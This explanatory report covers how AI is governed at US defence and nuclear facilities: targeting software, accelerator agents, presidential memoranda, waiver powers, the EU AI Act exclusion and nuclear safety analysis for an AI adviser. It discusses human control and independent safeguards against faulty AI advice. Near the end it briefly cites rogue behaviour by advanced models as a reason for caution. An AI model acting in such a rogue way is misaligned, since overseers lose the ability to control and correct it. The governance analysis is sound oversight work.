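# Safety governance of AI systems in government and defence facilities

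## Dangerous government facilities and the AI now working in them

Safety governance in a government or defence facility consists of the rules, analyses, checks and records intended to stop dangerous work from hurting people. This work includes building nuclear warheads, running reactors, storing explosives and growing pathogens, and many of the regimes that govern it are decades old. AI is now used in many of the same facilities. It helps commanders find targets, proposes settings for particle accelerators and, in a few cases, operates the equipment itself. It is still unclear whether regimes designed for reactors and weapons can also govern this software, and much depends on where it is used and what it can affect.

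### Laboratories, armed forces and intelligence agencies

Three of the US Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design and engineer the country's nuclear weapons. The department's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) lists current and planned uses of AI, including the design, manufacture and surveillance of warheads, the detection of intruders at laboratory sites and the control of fusion plasmas. Laboratory staff gave public demonstrations in April 2026, and the department's *2026 Demo Schedule* (2026) includes sessions on real-time control of fusion experiments and on autonomous nuclear reactors. The strategy describes the autonomous reactor as still in development.

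The use of AI is further along at particle accelerators, where it can take different roles in the same job. An accelerator drives a thin beam of subatomic particles to a large fraction of the speed of light, and operators must keep adjusting magnets and other components to hold the beam in shape. A stray beam can damage the machine, and the radiation would injure anyone standing too close. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, scientists are training models to predict what the beam looks like at a given moment and suggest adjustments for operators to make. This is a decision-support system, meaning software that ranks, recommends or warns while a person formally decides. The Facility for Rare Isotope Beams (FRIB), a research accelerator at Michigan State University, is working with Los Alamos on what it calls "online autonomous tuning", in which machine learning would make the adjustments. That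 would be a control system, meaning software that acts on equipment directly.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California uses AI for more than tuning. At its Advanced Light Source, a synchrotron (a ring-shaped accelerator that produces intense X-rays), physicists can type a request in ordinary language to a program named the Accelerator Assistant. According to Berkeley Lab, the program then finds the relevant machine signals, retrieves old data, writes its own analysis scripts, works through the accelerator's control system and returns results. It is an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out several steps itself, using other software or machines. *Agentic AI for Multi-Stage Physics Experiments* (2025) presents it as the first AI agent built on language models to go into service at a working synchrotron.

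These arrangements differ mainly in what the AI is permitted to do. Engineers could turn the adviser at Los Alamos into a controller by giving it write access to the magnets, without altering the model, and a safety regime that covered only the model would miss the change. Laboratories are planning such shifts. Eight facilities are installing an agent named Osprey to help operators reach machine parameters faster, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *AI-boosted particle accelerator operations & design* describes the wider aim as operation ranging from AI-assisted to fully autonomous. Los Alamos has also released URSA, a team of agents that plans experiments, runs simulations and analyses the results (Los Alamos, *Meet URSA*, 2026). Darío Gil, the department's undersecretary for science, said in December 2026 that the department was already deploying agents across its laboratories and working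 toward a broader network (Dille, *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research*, 2026).

The armed forces use AI on a larger scale and closer to lethal force. Their best-known system is Maven, which the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, renamed the Department of War in 2025) began in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, told a House subcommittee in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that analysts at the time spent sixteen-hour days watching such video. His office became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, according to Newsroom America. Today's Maven Smart System, a platform from Palantir, shows commanders imagery, intercepted signals and other intelligence on one screen.

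Maven is decision-support software, meaning that it makes proposals and people choose. The pace of its use makes that description somewhat less convincing. Stanley told the subcommittee that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in the 2026 campaign against Iran, and had cut targeting timelines from days to seconds. Stanley later said the strikes took 38 days (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), which averages about one target every four minutes. Many people decide in parallel and some targets may have been in preparation for weeks, so the average does not prove that anyone approved a strike without thinking. It does show how many decisions people have to judge if human judgement is the safeguard. The Pentagon is also testing Swarm Forge, a programme for semi-autonomous drone swarms in which software steers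 the vehicles.

Intelligence agencies disclose the least. Parts of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, lost access to Anthropic's model Mythos 5 in June 2026 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The Energy Department, which has its own intelligence office, is developing language-model tools to make finished intelligence reports faster and more accurate. The danger in this setting is less physical than in a laboratory. A wrong assessment causes harm when somebody acts on it, perhaps months later and in another agency, and by then the harm may be hard to recognise as an accident.

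### How much AI there is

By February 2026 the Pentagon had counted 378 AI use cases, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. A use case is a specific scenario in which someone uses AI, so the figure is not a count of programs or users, and it does not distinguish harmless uses from deadly ones. The cases GAO examined included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

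Since December 2025, Pentagon staff have had access to GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial AI models. By September 2026, 1.7 million of about 3 million personnel had used it, and roughly half a million used it nearly every day, according to a senior official cited in Harper (2026), *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*. Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 in September. Stanley's statement in May put the number of agents deployed through GenAI.mil at over 60,000, although another official had said earlier in the year that staff had created 100,000. The larger number may include agents that people built but never used.

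Most of this is presumably office work, and a safety regime that regulated all of it as strictly as a reactor would create too much paperwork to function. But it is not always obvious which uses need stricter rules. One of Stanley's examples is a GenAI.mil agent that gives real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict, and its bad advice could matter much more than a badly drafted memo.

### An owner that regulates itself

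Outsiders can force a private chemical works to change. An inspector can close it, an insurer can raise its premium, injured neighbours can sue and customers can buy elsewhere. At a weapons laboratory or a military base, the state owns the site, runs it or hires the contractor that does, writes the safety rules, and decides who may know what happens inside. The rules for AI in US national security come from the president, most recently in a 2026 memorandum, and from the departments themselves. An outside inspector needs a clearance from the state, and a court may need evidence that the state can withhold.

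Markets also have little control over how these facilities use AI. A supplier can attach conditions to the use of its model, but the Pentagon doesn't want conditions that might limit lawful military applications. According to GAO, its January 2026 AI strategy called for models without such usage policies. In the NSA's case, the limit came from the White House.

More of these systems are likely to be secret in future. The Pentagon intends to put the most capable commercial models on its secret and top-secret networks and into special access programmes, which only a short list of people may know about. In October 2026 it also launched a pilot that uses AI to manage classification (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). AI may therefore influence which documents outsiders can read, including documents about AI systems.

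Some people inside these facilities do care about safety. An army has strong reasons of its own to prevent explosions in its magazines. It also has reason to keep some details secret, since a public account of how to confuse a targeting system would help an enemy. But self-regulation lacks a reliable way to correct the owner. If a department misjudges a risk or puts speed ahead of caution, few people outside can see the error and fewer can overrule it. The internal checks may also fall short. Pentagon projects do not always follow the department's own AI guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). The office that oversees responsible use had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

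### The exclusion in the EU AI Act

Civil AI law mostly does not apply inside these facilities, and the European Union's AI Act is the clearest example. The Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Article 2(3), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 2*, exempts any system marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies regardless of the type of entity, so it covers a private contractor running a targeting system for an army as well as the army itself.

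The exclusion depends on purpose, which must be exclusively military. The Act does not apply to an image-recognition model that a navy buys to watch the fence of a submarine base. If the harbour police next door use the same model on ferry passengers, the purpose is no longer exclusively military, and the Act can apply to the police use. State ownership alone does not exempt a laboratory that makes medical isotopes. The exclusion therefore covers some harmless military software while leaving some hazardous government sites within the Act.

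*Recital 24* of the EU AI Act gives two reasons for excluding AI used for military, defence and national security purposes. National security belongs to the member states under the EU treaties, and defence is subject to public international law, which the legislators considered a more suitable framework. A weakness of the second reason is that international law has many rules about whom a state may attack, but very few about how engineers should test the software that runs a cooling pump on a naval base.

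The scope of the exclusion is unsettled. Negotiators added it in the final stages of their talks, and according to an analysis on the legal forum Verfassungsblog, it fits poorly with earlier EU case law, so a future court ruling could narrow it. According to the same analysis, it is doubtful that anyone can clearly separate national security, which the Act excludes, from public security, which it covers. American exemptions can be more modest in form. Federal agencies must submit inventories of their AI uses, but GAO notes that the Pentagon is exempt. An auditor's report made the Pentagon's 378 use cases public.

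### Safety, security and lawfulness

A few terms have fixed meanings in this field. A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as the radiation in an accelerator tunnel. Risk combines how bad the harm would be with how likely it is, so locking the tunnel door lowers the risk without changing the hazard. An audit is a check of records and practice against a stated standard by people who did not do the work. An incident is an unplanned event that caused or could have caused harm, and an incident that caused no harm is called a near miss.

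A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. This definition comes from a British defence standard, which *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) takes as its starting point. Britain's nuclear industry adopted the method in 1965 in response to the 1957 fire at Windscale, a reactor site that made plutonium for the state's bombs. The regulator would set goals, and the operator, who knew the plant, would have to argue that it met them. This approach suits fast-changing technology, for which detailed rules soon go out of date. But the paper also reports that robust evidence for the method's effectiveness is lacking, and that it can become a paperwork exercise, as a review found after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006.

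Safety in this sense concerns accidents. People often confuse it with security, which deals with attackers, and with the legality of a system's use. If a targeting model marks a bus as a missile launcher because its training images contained too few buses, the failure is one of safety. If it makes the same mistake because an enemy tampered with those images, the failure is one of security. If the model works perfectly but the commander orders a strike that the law of war forbids, the problem is legal, and more testing would not fix it. The distinction matters because different officials, with different powers, handle each kind of problem. The Pentagon's label, Responsible AI, covers safety and trustworthiness as well as lawful and ethical principles, and a project can look strong on one of these and be weak on another.

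### The parts of a safety regime

Suppose a laboratory wants AI to manage the cooling of a radioactive store. It starts with the rules, which set out what the laboratory must do and who may grant a waiver, a formal permission not to do it. Analysts then work out what could go wrong in the store and which controls would prevent it. Software engineers test the program, document it and restrict who may change it. A named official must accept or refuse the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after these measures. Once the system runs, operating procedures tell staff when to rely on it, when to override it and who has the authority to shut it down. Auditors return at intervals to check whether staff follow the written requirements, and watchdogs from outside the department may do so too if they have access. When something goes wrong, or nearly does, staff report it and investigators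 look for the cause. The last step is to decide who is held responsible for any harm, whether through discipline, compensation or prosecution.

Most of the public evidence on how these parts work is American and British, because those two states publish the most. The US Congress holds open hearings, where Stanley's figures became public, and a Senate committee report led GAO to examine the Pentagon's AI. Britain publishes defence safety standards and has allowed some severe inquiries into its accidents. China and Russia have comparable weapons sites but release far less about how they run them. Even the American record is uneven. Much of it comes from departments describing their own work, sometimes while asking for money, and it covers accelerators and office tools in more detail than systems on classified networks.

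## Who makes the rules for AI in US national security, and who can waive them

American rules for military and intelligence AI come from four levels of government. Congress passes statutes and puts most of its AI provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. The president issues memorandums that bind the departments. Each department writes its own directives, and bases, commands and laboratories turn these into local rules for their staff. Fewer people have to agree to change or waive a rule made at a lower level.

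For example, a 2025 statute requires the Pentagon to draw up procedures for testing AI models, and a 2026 presidential memorandum orders standard test methods across the national security agencies. A Pentagon directive can then specify which office runs the tests and who signs the result. On an air base, a local rule might bar anyone from using a new model to plan munitions movements until the signed result is on file. A base commander can withdraw a rule that started on the base, and the defense secretary can withdraw a directive, but neither can withdraw the statute.

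The two lower levels leave a lot of room for interpretation. According to GAO, the Pentagon's AI office issues guidance on responsible use, while the armed services and defence agencies carry it out with their own staff and money. A 2022 plan divided this work into 64 lines of effort. A later strategy let each organisation proceed according to its own assessment of its maturity, so two bases may follow the same policy quite differently.

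### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

President Biden signed the previous presidential rules, National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), in October 2024. An accompanying framework set out the details. According to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, the framework prohibited certain uses of AI, identified high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing their risks. For example, it banned removing humans from the steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The minimum practices included a risk assessment, realistic testing and human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer could waive one of these practices, but only after a written assessment of the risk in that particular case.

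President Trump ended NSM-25 after about nineteen months, with a single sentence in its successor, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) of 5 June 2026. The new memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026), covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with national security roles, and has four pillars. Under "adoption", agencies must make the most advanced models available to staff without delay. Under "adaptation", they should start from commercial or open-source products and build their own where security or the mission requires it. "Assurance" concerns whether the systems work and who controls them. "Accountability" forbids the use of AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance.

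The assurance pillar of NSPM-11 matters most for safety, although the memorandum never uses that word. Systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test them. A system is controllable if people can watch how it runs and what results it produces, and can correct it when necessary. This definition is broad enough to cover an operator who can stop a drone in mid-flight, and perhaps also an analyst who reads last week's logs and orders a software fix. The memorandum sets no time limit for the correction, though in an accelerator tunnel such a delay could kill someone.

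Agencies must also ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This is meant to stop a supplier from switching off a system during a war, but a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault may also have to wait for permission to repair it.

The accountability pillar makes commanders and agency heads answerable only for "these obligations", meaning those in the same paragraph, which concern speech, bias, surveillance and privacy. They don't cover an explosion caused by a faulty model, although other military rules may make someone answerable for it.

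Trump gave the agencies 90 days for some tasks and 120 days for others.

| Due in 2026 | Task under NSPM-11 | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Update the directive on autonomous weapons | Defense secretary |
| 3 September | Issue a governance policy for AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office |
| 3 September | Issue a classified annex | Not named |
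| 3 September | Plan access to computing, including an AI test range | President's science adviser and the budget office |
| 3 October | Speed up purchases of advanced models from several suppliers | Pentagon and intelligence agencies |
| 3 October | Form partnerships with companies to protect their models | Pentagon, Energy Department, intelligence director and NSA |
| 3 October | Start shared exchanges of data and models | Pentagon, Energy Department, intelligence director and NSA |
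| 3 October | Begin setting up a reserve of outside AI experts | Office of Personnel Management |
| 3 October | Develop and introduce a training curriculum | Intelligence director and Pentagon |
| 3 October | Write a joint strategy for risk management and assurance | Intelligence director, Pentagon and NSA |
| 3 October | Submit standard methods for testing | Pentagon, through the NSA, and intelligence director |

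By early December 2026, three months after the deadline, the Pentagon had not publicly announced an updated directive on autonomous weapons. Outsiders may never see some of the other items, so it is hard to check whether they are delivered. The annex is secret. The risk strategy and the test methods go first to White House officials for review, and agencies will publish the test methods only "where appropriate".

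### The Pentagon's strategy and its waiver board

On 9 January 2026, five months before NSPM-11, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a six-page memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). Its main theme is speed. Suppliers' newest models should reach the forces within 30 days of public release. Seven flagship projects, including Swarm Forge and GenAI.mil, must show progress every month and are measured on how quickly they deploy. Future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and what it does for the mission. Planners whose exercises make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review.

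Hegseth also changed the department's definition of responsible AI, which now includes the demand for models without restrictive usage policies. The department's buyers had 180 days, until 8 July, to start putting "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services. The demand was central to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which wanted to keep its model out of lethal autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Usage rules can also be meant to prevent accidents. For example, a supplier might bar its model from operating machinery because the model makes too many mistakes. Letting that model run a crane in an ammunition depot would still be lawful, so the new clause would leave the supplier no ground to object.

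The strategy also calls for removing "blockers", including test and evaluation, certification, and authorisations to operate (formal permissions to run software on a military network). To clear them, Hegseth told the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

Read literally, that covers almost everything below an act of Congress. The board presumably cannot overrule the president, so in practice it can waive the Pentagon's own directives, instructions and local rules. These include most military safety standards, such as those for storing explosives. Hegseth may have had only paperwork in mind. One of the strategy's aims is to let one part of the department accept a security review that another has finished, and skipping the repeat loses little safety. But the board could use the same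 power to waive a test that nobody has done yet.

### What Congress put into law

Statute is the firmest layer of rules because the board's power is limited. A president cannot revoke an act of Congress by memorandum, and a secretary can waive one only where the act allows it. For the same reason, GAO recommended in October 2026 that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out GAO's earlier AI recommendations.

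The main provisions are in the NDAA for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, three weeks before Hegseth's strategy. Section 1533 requires a team from across the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must include performance standards, documentation, testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with ethical principles. The text in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, sets the timetable:

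- 1 June 2026: the Pentagon establishes the team.
- 1 January 2027: it names functional leads, the organisations that will set assessment standards in their own fields.
- 1 June 2027: the team completes the framework.
- 1 January 2028: the Pentagon finishes assessing its major AI systems.
- 31 December 2030: the team closes, after the Pentagon has chosen a successor.

This is slow compared with Hegseth's target of 30 days for each new model, and suppliers may replace a model several times before anyone assesses it under the framework. The definition of a major system is also a problem. A system must have at least 500 users a year, be in operational use, and be tied to an information system whose compromise would do serious damage. A program that manages ventilation in an explosives store, with a dozen operators, would not qualify however many people an error might kill, while an office assistant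 with thousands of users could.

The section sets few consequences for failure. The Pentagon must assess each major system, but the section does not require it to withdraw one that performs badly. The Pentagon must also brief Congress within 30 days of completing each step, so no briefing is due on a step it never completes.

Two other sections cover the intelligence agencies. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025), as reproduced by ETO AGORA, requires every agency head to track and evaluate the performance of the agency's AI, including its safety and lawfulness. The section's only deadline is for an efficiency measure. By 18 December 2026, the intelligence community's chief information officer must identify widely used systems that other agencies could reuse.

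The next section is closer to a safety rule. Under ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, the intelligence community's chief AI officer must set testing standards "in proportion to risk" for common tasks such as translation and object recognition. Nuclear safety uses the same graded approach, matching the depth of the checks to the size of the hazard. The officer must also set standards for a secure computing environment where agencies can test models before buying them. Existing AI policies must apply "to the greatest extent possible" to public models hosted on classified networks. Congress set no deadline for these requirements, and Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* describes the two sections as a high-level overview.

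*Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) lists narrower provisions of the act, including a cybersecurity policy for military AI, security standards that will become terms of procurement contracts, and more congressional oversight of autonomous weapons. Kraus also doubts that the Pentagon will apply the assessment framework as cautiously as Congress wrote it, given the tone of the January strategy. The doubt is reasonable, because Section 1533 requires testing procedures but lets the team decide what they are. If the team asks for six weeks of trials, it is unclear whether those six weeks are a statutory requirement or one that the board may waive.

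### The office that both speeds up AI and assesses it

Section 1533 puts the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer in charge of the assessment team. Cameron Stanley holds that job and heads the office, which has been renamed the Super Intelligence Office. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reported that existing programmes continue under the new name. The announcement describes the office's duty as getting tools to the forces "at speed and scale" and doesn't mention assessment.

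The change follows a September executive order that tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the renaming does not alter existing AI regulations, which would take legislation. The assessment duties in section 1533 therefore still stand, but it has become harder to see who carries them out. The office's redesigned website lists only Stanley and a principal deputy, and spokespersons would not confirm who runs Maven.

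Until August 2025, the office's head reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense, an arrangement that a former deputy secretary said was meant to produce an "empowered" office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. The Pentagon then moved the office under the under secretary for research and engineering, who is also the Pentagon's chief technology officer and whom Hegseth later told to create the waiver board. In January 2026, the department dissolved three overlapping bodies that oversaw innovation and replaced them with a single group under the same under secretary, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The official who leads the assessment of AI models therefore works for the one who can waive the Pentagon's own rules about them, and both have orders to move faster.

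### How nuclear exemptions work

Nuclear facilities have dealt with requests for exceptions to strict rules for decades. Under Part 820 of the Energy Department's regulations, a contractor that wants relief from a nuclear safety requirement must apply for an exemption. The senior official responsible for the work may grant it only if it is lawful, creates no undue risk to workers, the public or the environment, is consistent with safe operation, and responds to special circumstances. If the requirement comes from a departmental order on nuclear safety, a central technical authority must also agree. This authority is a senior official with expert staff who is responsible for maintaining the safety requirements. The official belongs to the same department, but the need for a second approval prevents a manager who is behind schedule from granting the exemption alone.

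Hegseth's strategy doesn't set a test that waivers must pass, give them an expiry date or require an engineer to agree to them. The board may have adopted stricter rules since January, but the strategy doesn't require it to.

On paper, the waivers for keeping a disfavoured supplier are stricter than those for skipping the Pentagon's own testing rules. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. An agency head may make an exception for up to a year, but must take measures to reduce the risk and report the exception in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. Section 1532 of the defence act bans the Chinese company DeepSeek's models and some other foreign AI from the Pentagon. The secretary may waive that ban only case by case and for listed purposes such as research or counterterrorism, according to the Congressional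 Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

### The argument over speed

The government argues that delay is itself a risk. In Hegseth's words, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* blames NSM-25 for ideological mandates and for a dependence on single suppliers that left troops exposed. Some outside experts share the worry about pace. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* argues that adoption will decide whether the American or the Chinese military wins the AI race, and that the military doesn't have to choose between speed and responsible use. It objected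 to the AI office's 2025 move under research because this made AI look like an experiment.

This argument is strongest in combat, where a slow warning system can be as deadly as a faulty one. It is much weaker at a munitions depot or a plutonium store, where waiting another month for test results rarely exposes anyone to an enemy. Hegseth's strategy applies the wartime approach to the whole department, with no exception for hazardous sites.

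EPIC's main objection to NSPM-11 is that it pays "lip service" to rights without giving agencies concrete steps to protect them. EPIC also points out that the text refers to the privacy of American citizens, although constitutional protections extend to noncitizens in the United States. EPIC is right that nothing in NSPM-11 itself replaces the old lists of banned and high-impact uses. However, the governance policy due on 3 September is supposed to resemble the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate, and those rules set minimum practices for high-impact AI. How much protection has been lost therefore depends largely on that policy.

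In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, two former officials give the memorandum mixed reviews. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, sees more continuity than change and approves of the emphasis on human responsibility. He is less sure that people will trust this White House to carry it out, since accountability depends on officials who respect institutional checks. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, reads the memorandum as an attempt to pursue both speed and safeguards. Under Biden, a civilian standards body ran voluntary tests of advanced models. The new policy brings testing inside the national security agencies and writes assurance into contracts. Nguyen warns that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it, and that nobody has settled who decides which uses are lawful.

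Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees US policy becoming more cautious. On 2 June, three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed an executive order that lets developers voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government review before release. Klare connects the shift to rogue behaviour by advanced models, the government's quarrel with Anthropic, and the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model. The text of NSPM-11 gives this reading some support, since Hegseth had treated testing as a possible obstacle and Trump made it an obligation. But much of the new caution concerns what suppliers might do to the government, and NSPM-11 leaves the waiver board in place.

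Nguyen wants Congress to turn the memorandum's main safeguards into law, and legislators have taken some steps towards this. In the summer, a Senate panel approved new provisions on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). In October, a bipartisan bill proposed new reporting requirements on commercial models in military use, but only voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the fiscal 2027 defence act on 8 December, but the act will not bind the waiver board until it becomes law.

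## Safety analysis before a nuclear facility may operate

Before a contractor can run a plutonium building or a reactor for the US Department of Energy, it must explain in writing how the facility could hurt people and what will prevent this, and the department must approve the explanation. This requirement is in 10 CFR 830 (Part 830 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations), whose current wording dates from the department's *Nuclear Safety Management* (2020). The Pentagon's waiver board has no power over this rule because the rule belongs to the Department of Energy.

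The rule excludes the navy's reactor programme and anything that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the civil regulator, already licenses. Its safety-analysis requirements also do not apply to particle accelerators, which the department regulates separately. The accelerator software at Los Alamos and Berkeley, which is among the most advanced AI at the laboratories, therefore does not have to go through this procedure.

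### From hazards to controls

Suppose a weapons laboratory wants an AI system to advise operators on ventilation in a building where staff handle plutonium powder. Plutonium is most dangerous when people inhale it. Fans therefore keep the workrooms at a lower air pressure than the corridors, so any leak draws air inwards, and filters trap particles before the exhaust leaves the building. The system would use pressure readings, fan speeds and filter data to recommend fan settings, which an operator could accept or reject.

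The contractor starts by defining the work and identifying its hazards. The description of the work should cover the AI adviser's role, including what data it receives and whether it can change a setting on its own. Plutonium is listed as a hazard even if good software would make a release unlikely.

The contractor must also give the building a hazard category, based on how much radioactive material it holds and what a release could do. Category 1 has the highest potential consequences, and category 3 has the lowest that still require a safety analysis. Buildings below category 3 have to meet only the rule's quality requirements. If the plutonium puts the building in category 2, adding the adviser doesn't change the category, because software brings in no radioactive material. The category therefore can't be used to tell when a building starts to rely on AI.

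The next step, analysing what could go wrong, must evaluate normal, abnormal and accident conditions, including outside events such as earthquakes. It must also consider whether to examine accidents more severe than the building's design allows for. Part 830 does not mention AI, but the AI adviser's failures matter if they could help to cause a release or make one worse, as several of them could.

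| Failure of the adviser | Possible effect in the building |
|---|---|
| It recommends too little exhaust | Contaminated air leaks into the corridors |
| It trusts a broken gauge | The advice looks sensible while the real pressure gets worse |
| It gives no advice, or gives it late | Operators who wait for it lose time during a fire or spill |
| It makes the same mistake about the main and standby fans | Both fans fail to protect the rooms at once |
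| It recommends keeping a worn filter | Particles from a later spill escape through the exhaust |

The contractor can identify the worst recommendation a model could make and assume that the operator follows it, since people often trust automated advice too readily. It does not have to work out why the model would make each mistake.

The contractor then chooses the controls. These include physical features, safety equipment, programmes such as training and maintenance, and limits on how staff may run the building. Equipment is "safety class" if the public needs it for protection from radioactive material. It is "safety significant" if it contributes greatly to protecting workers or to defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection. The contractor records the hazards, the possible accidents and the reasons for each control in the documented safety analysis. The graded approach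 applies to this document, so a simple facility may need only a short qualitative one.

### When the analysis can assume that the AI is wrong

Engineers can use the records of similar motors to estimate how often a fan motor fails. A new AI model in a particular building has no such record, so any estimate of how often it gives bad advice would have little evidence behind it. The contractor does not need that estimate if it assumes the advice is bad and shows that a simpler safeguard would still prevent the accident.

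In the plutonium building, the safeguard could be a pressure switch. If the air pressure in the rooms normally stays 40 to 60 pascals below that in the corridors, the switch could be set to start a standby fan and sound an alarm when the difference falls to 25 pascals, whatever the adviser recommends. The analysis can then assume that the adviser is always wrong, but only if the arrangement meets four conditions. The switch needs its own sensor, because a broken shared gauge could give both the switch and the adviser false readings. It must be impossible for the adviser, or an operator acting on its advice, to turn the switch off or change its setting. The fan must start quickly enough to prevent a leak, and staff must test the arrangement regularly.

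The safeguard has to match the error as well. A pressure switch offers no protection if the adviser recommends keeping a worn filter for another year, because air can flow normally through a filter that no longer traps particles. A fixed replacement date or a regular leak test would help, as long as the adviser could not postpone it. Without such a safeguard, the contractor would have to show that the adviser's recommendations on filters are reliable. The software would then be a safety control and would have to meet much stricter quality requirements.

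The same thing happens if the contractor credits the AI adviser with making the building safer. A contractor who counts on the adviser's early warnings to reduce the number of releases can no longer assume in the safety analysis that the adviser is wrong.

### Binding limits and government approval

The contractor uses the documented safety analysis to develop technical safety requirements, which set out what operators must and must not do. They can include operating limits, tests and inspections, administrative controls and design features that matter to safety. For the ventilation system, one requirement might set the minimum pressure difference at 25 pascals. Others might require staff to stop handling plutonium if the standby fan breaks down, or to test the pressure switch every three months.

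Operators must follow these requirements whatever the AI recommends. The department must approve the requirements before use, and the contractor must report any violation. The rule also bars contractors from using the graded approach to carry them out. The strictest requirements are the safety limits, which protect the physical barriers against an uncontrolled release. Under the Department of Energy's *General Statement of Safety Basis Policy*, an appendix to the rule, a contractor that violates a safety limit should get the department's permission before restarting the facility.

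In an emergency, contractors may depart from a technical safety requirement if people face imminent and significant harm and no permitted action is immediately apparent. In a plutonium building, a person designated in the requirements must approve the departure. The adviser could propose a departure but not authorise it.

The department's reviewers record their decision in a safety evaluation report and may attach conditions. For a new building or a major modification, the contractor must submit a preliminary documented safety analysis, and usually cannot buy materials or start construction until the department approves that analysis. The facility cannot operate until the safety evaluation report is issued. Adding an AI adviser to an existing building would count as a major modification only if it substantially changed the approved safety basis. Smaller changes go through a separate review.

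The quality of the department's review matters a great deal because, after approval, enforcement concentrates on whether the contractor works within the safety basis. The department can no longer penalise the contractor for the documents unless the information behind them was materially incomplete or inaccurate. If reviewers accept a bad assumption about the AI, the contractor could obey every limit and still run an unsafe building.

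### What nuclear regulators expect of AI

Civil nuclear regulators have published more about AI than Part 830 contains. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set out joint principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). The principles are neither requirements nor formal guidance, and the NRC does not regulate the weapons laboratories, but the reasoning applies equally well to those laboratories.

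The principles sort AI systems into four regions by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does without people. Developers may have more freedom when a failure would have little effect on safety. If a failure could do great harm but people can check the output before acting on it, they must check it thoroughly. The most demanding region covers systems whose failure could do great harm and whose output people have too little time to check. In that region, either the AI must work properly or sturdier equipment must contain its failures.

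A system can move between these regions without any change to its software. On an ordinary day, an operator has time to check the ventilation adviser's recommendation. During a fire, the operator may have only seconds, so the adviser would need the safeguards of a control system even though a person still formally decides.

An AI use that appears harmless can still affect reactor safety. In the regulators' example, an AI system analyses maintenance data at a power station and finds that staff can service the turbine less often. The turbine then shuts down unexpectedly more often. Each shutdown can also shut down the reactor, so the reactor's protection systems have to work more than they should. An analysis limited to the turbine would miss this effect on the reactor.

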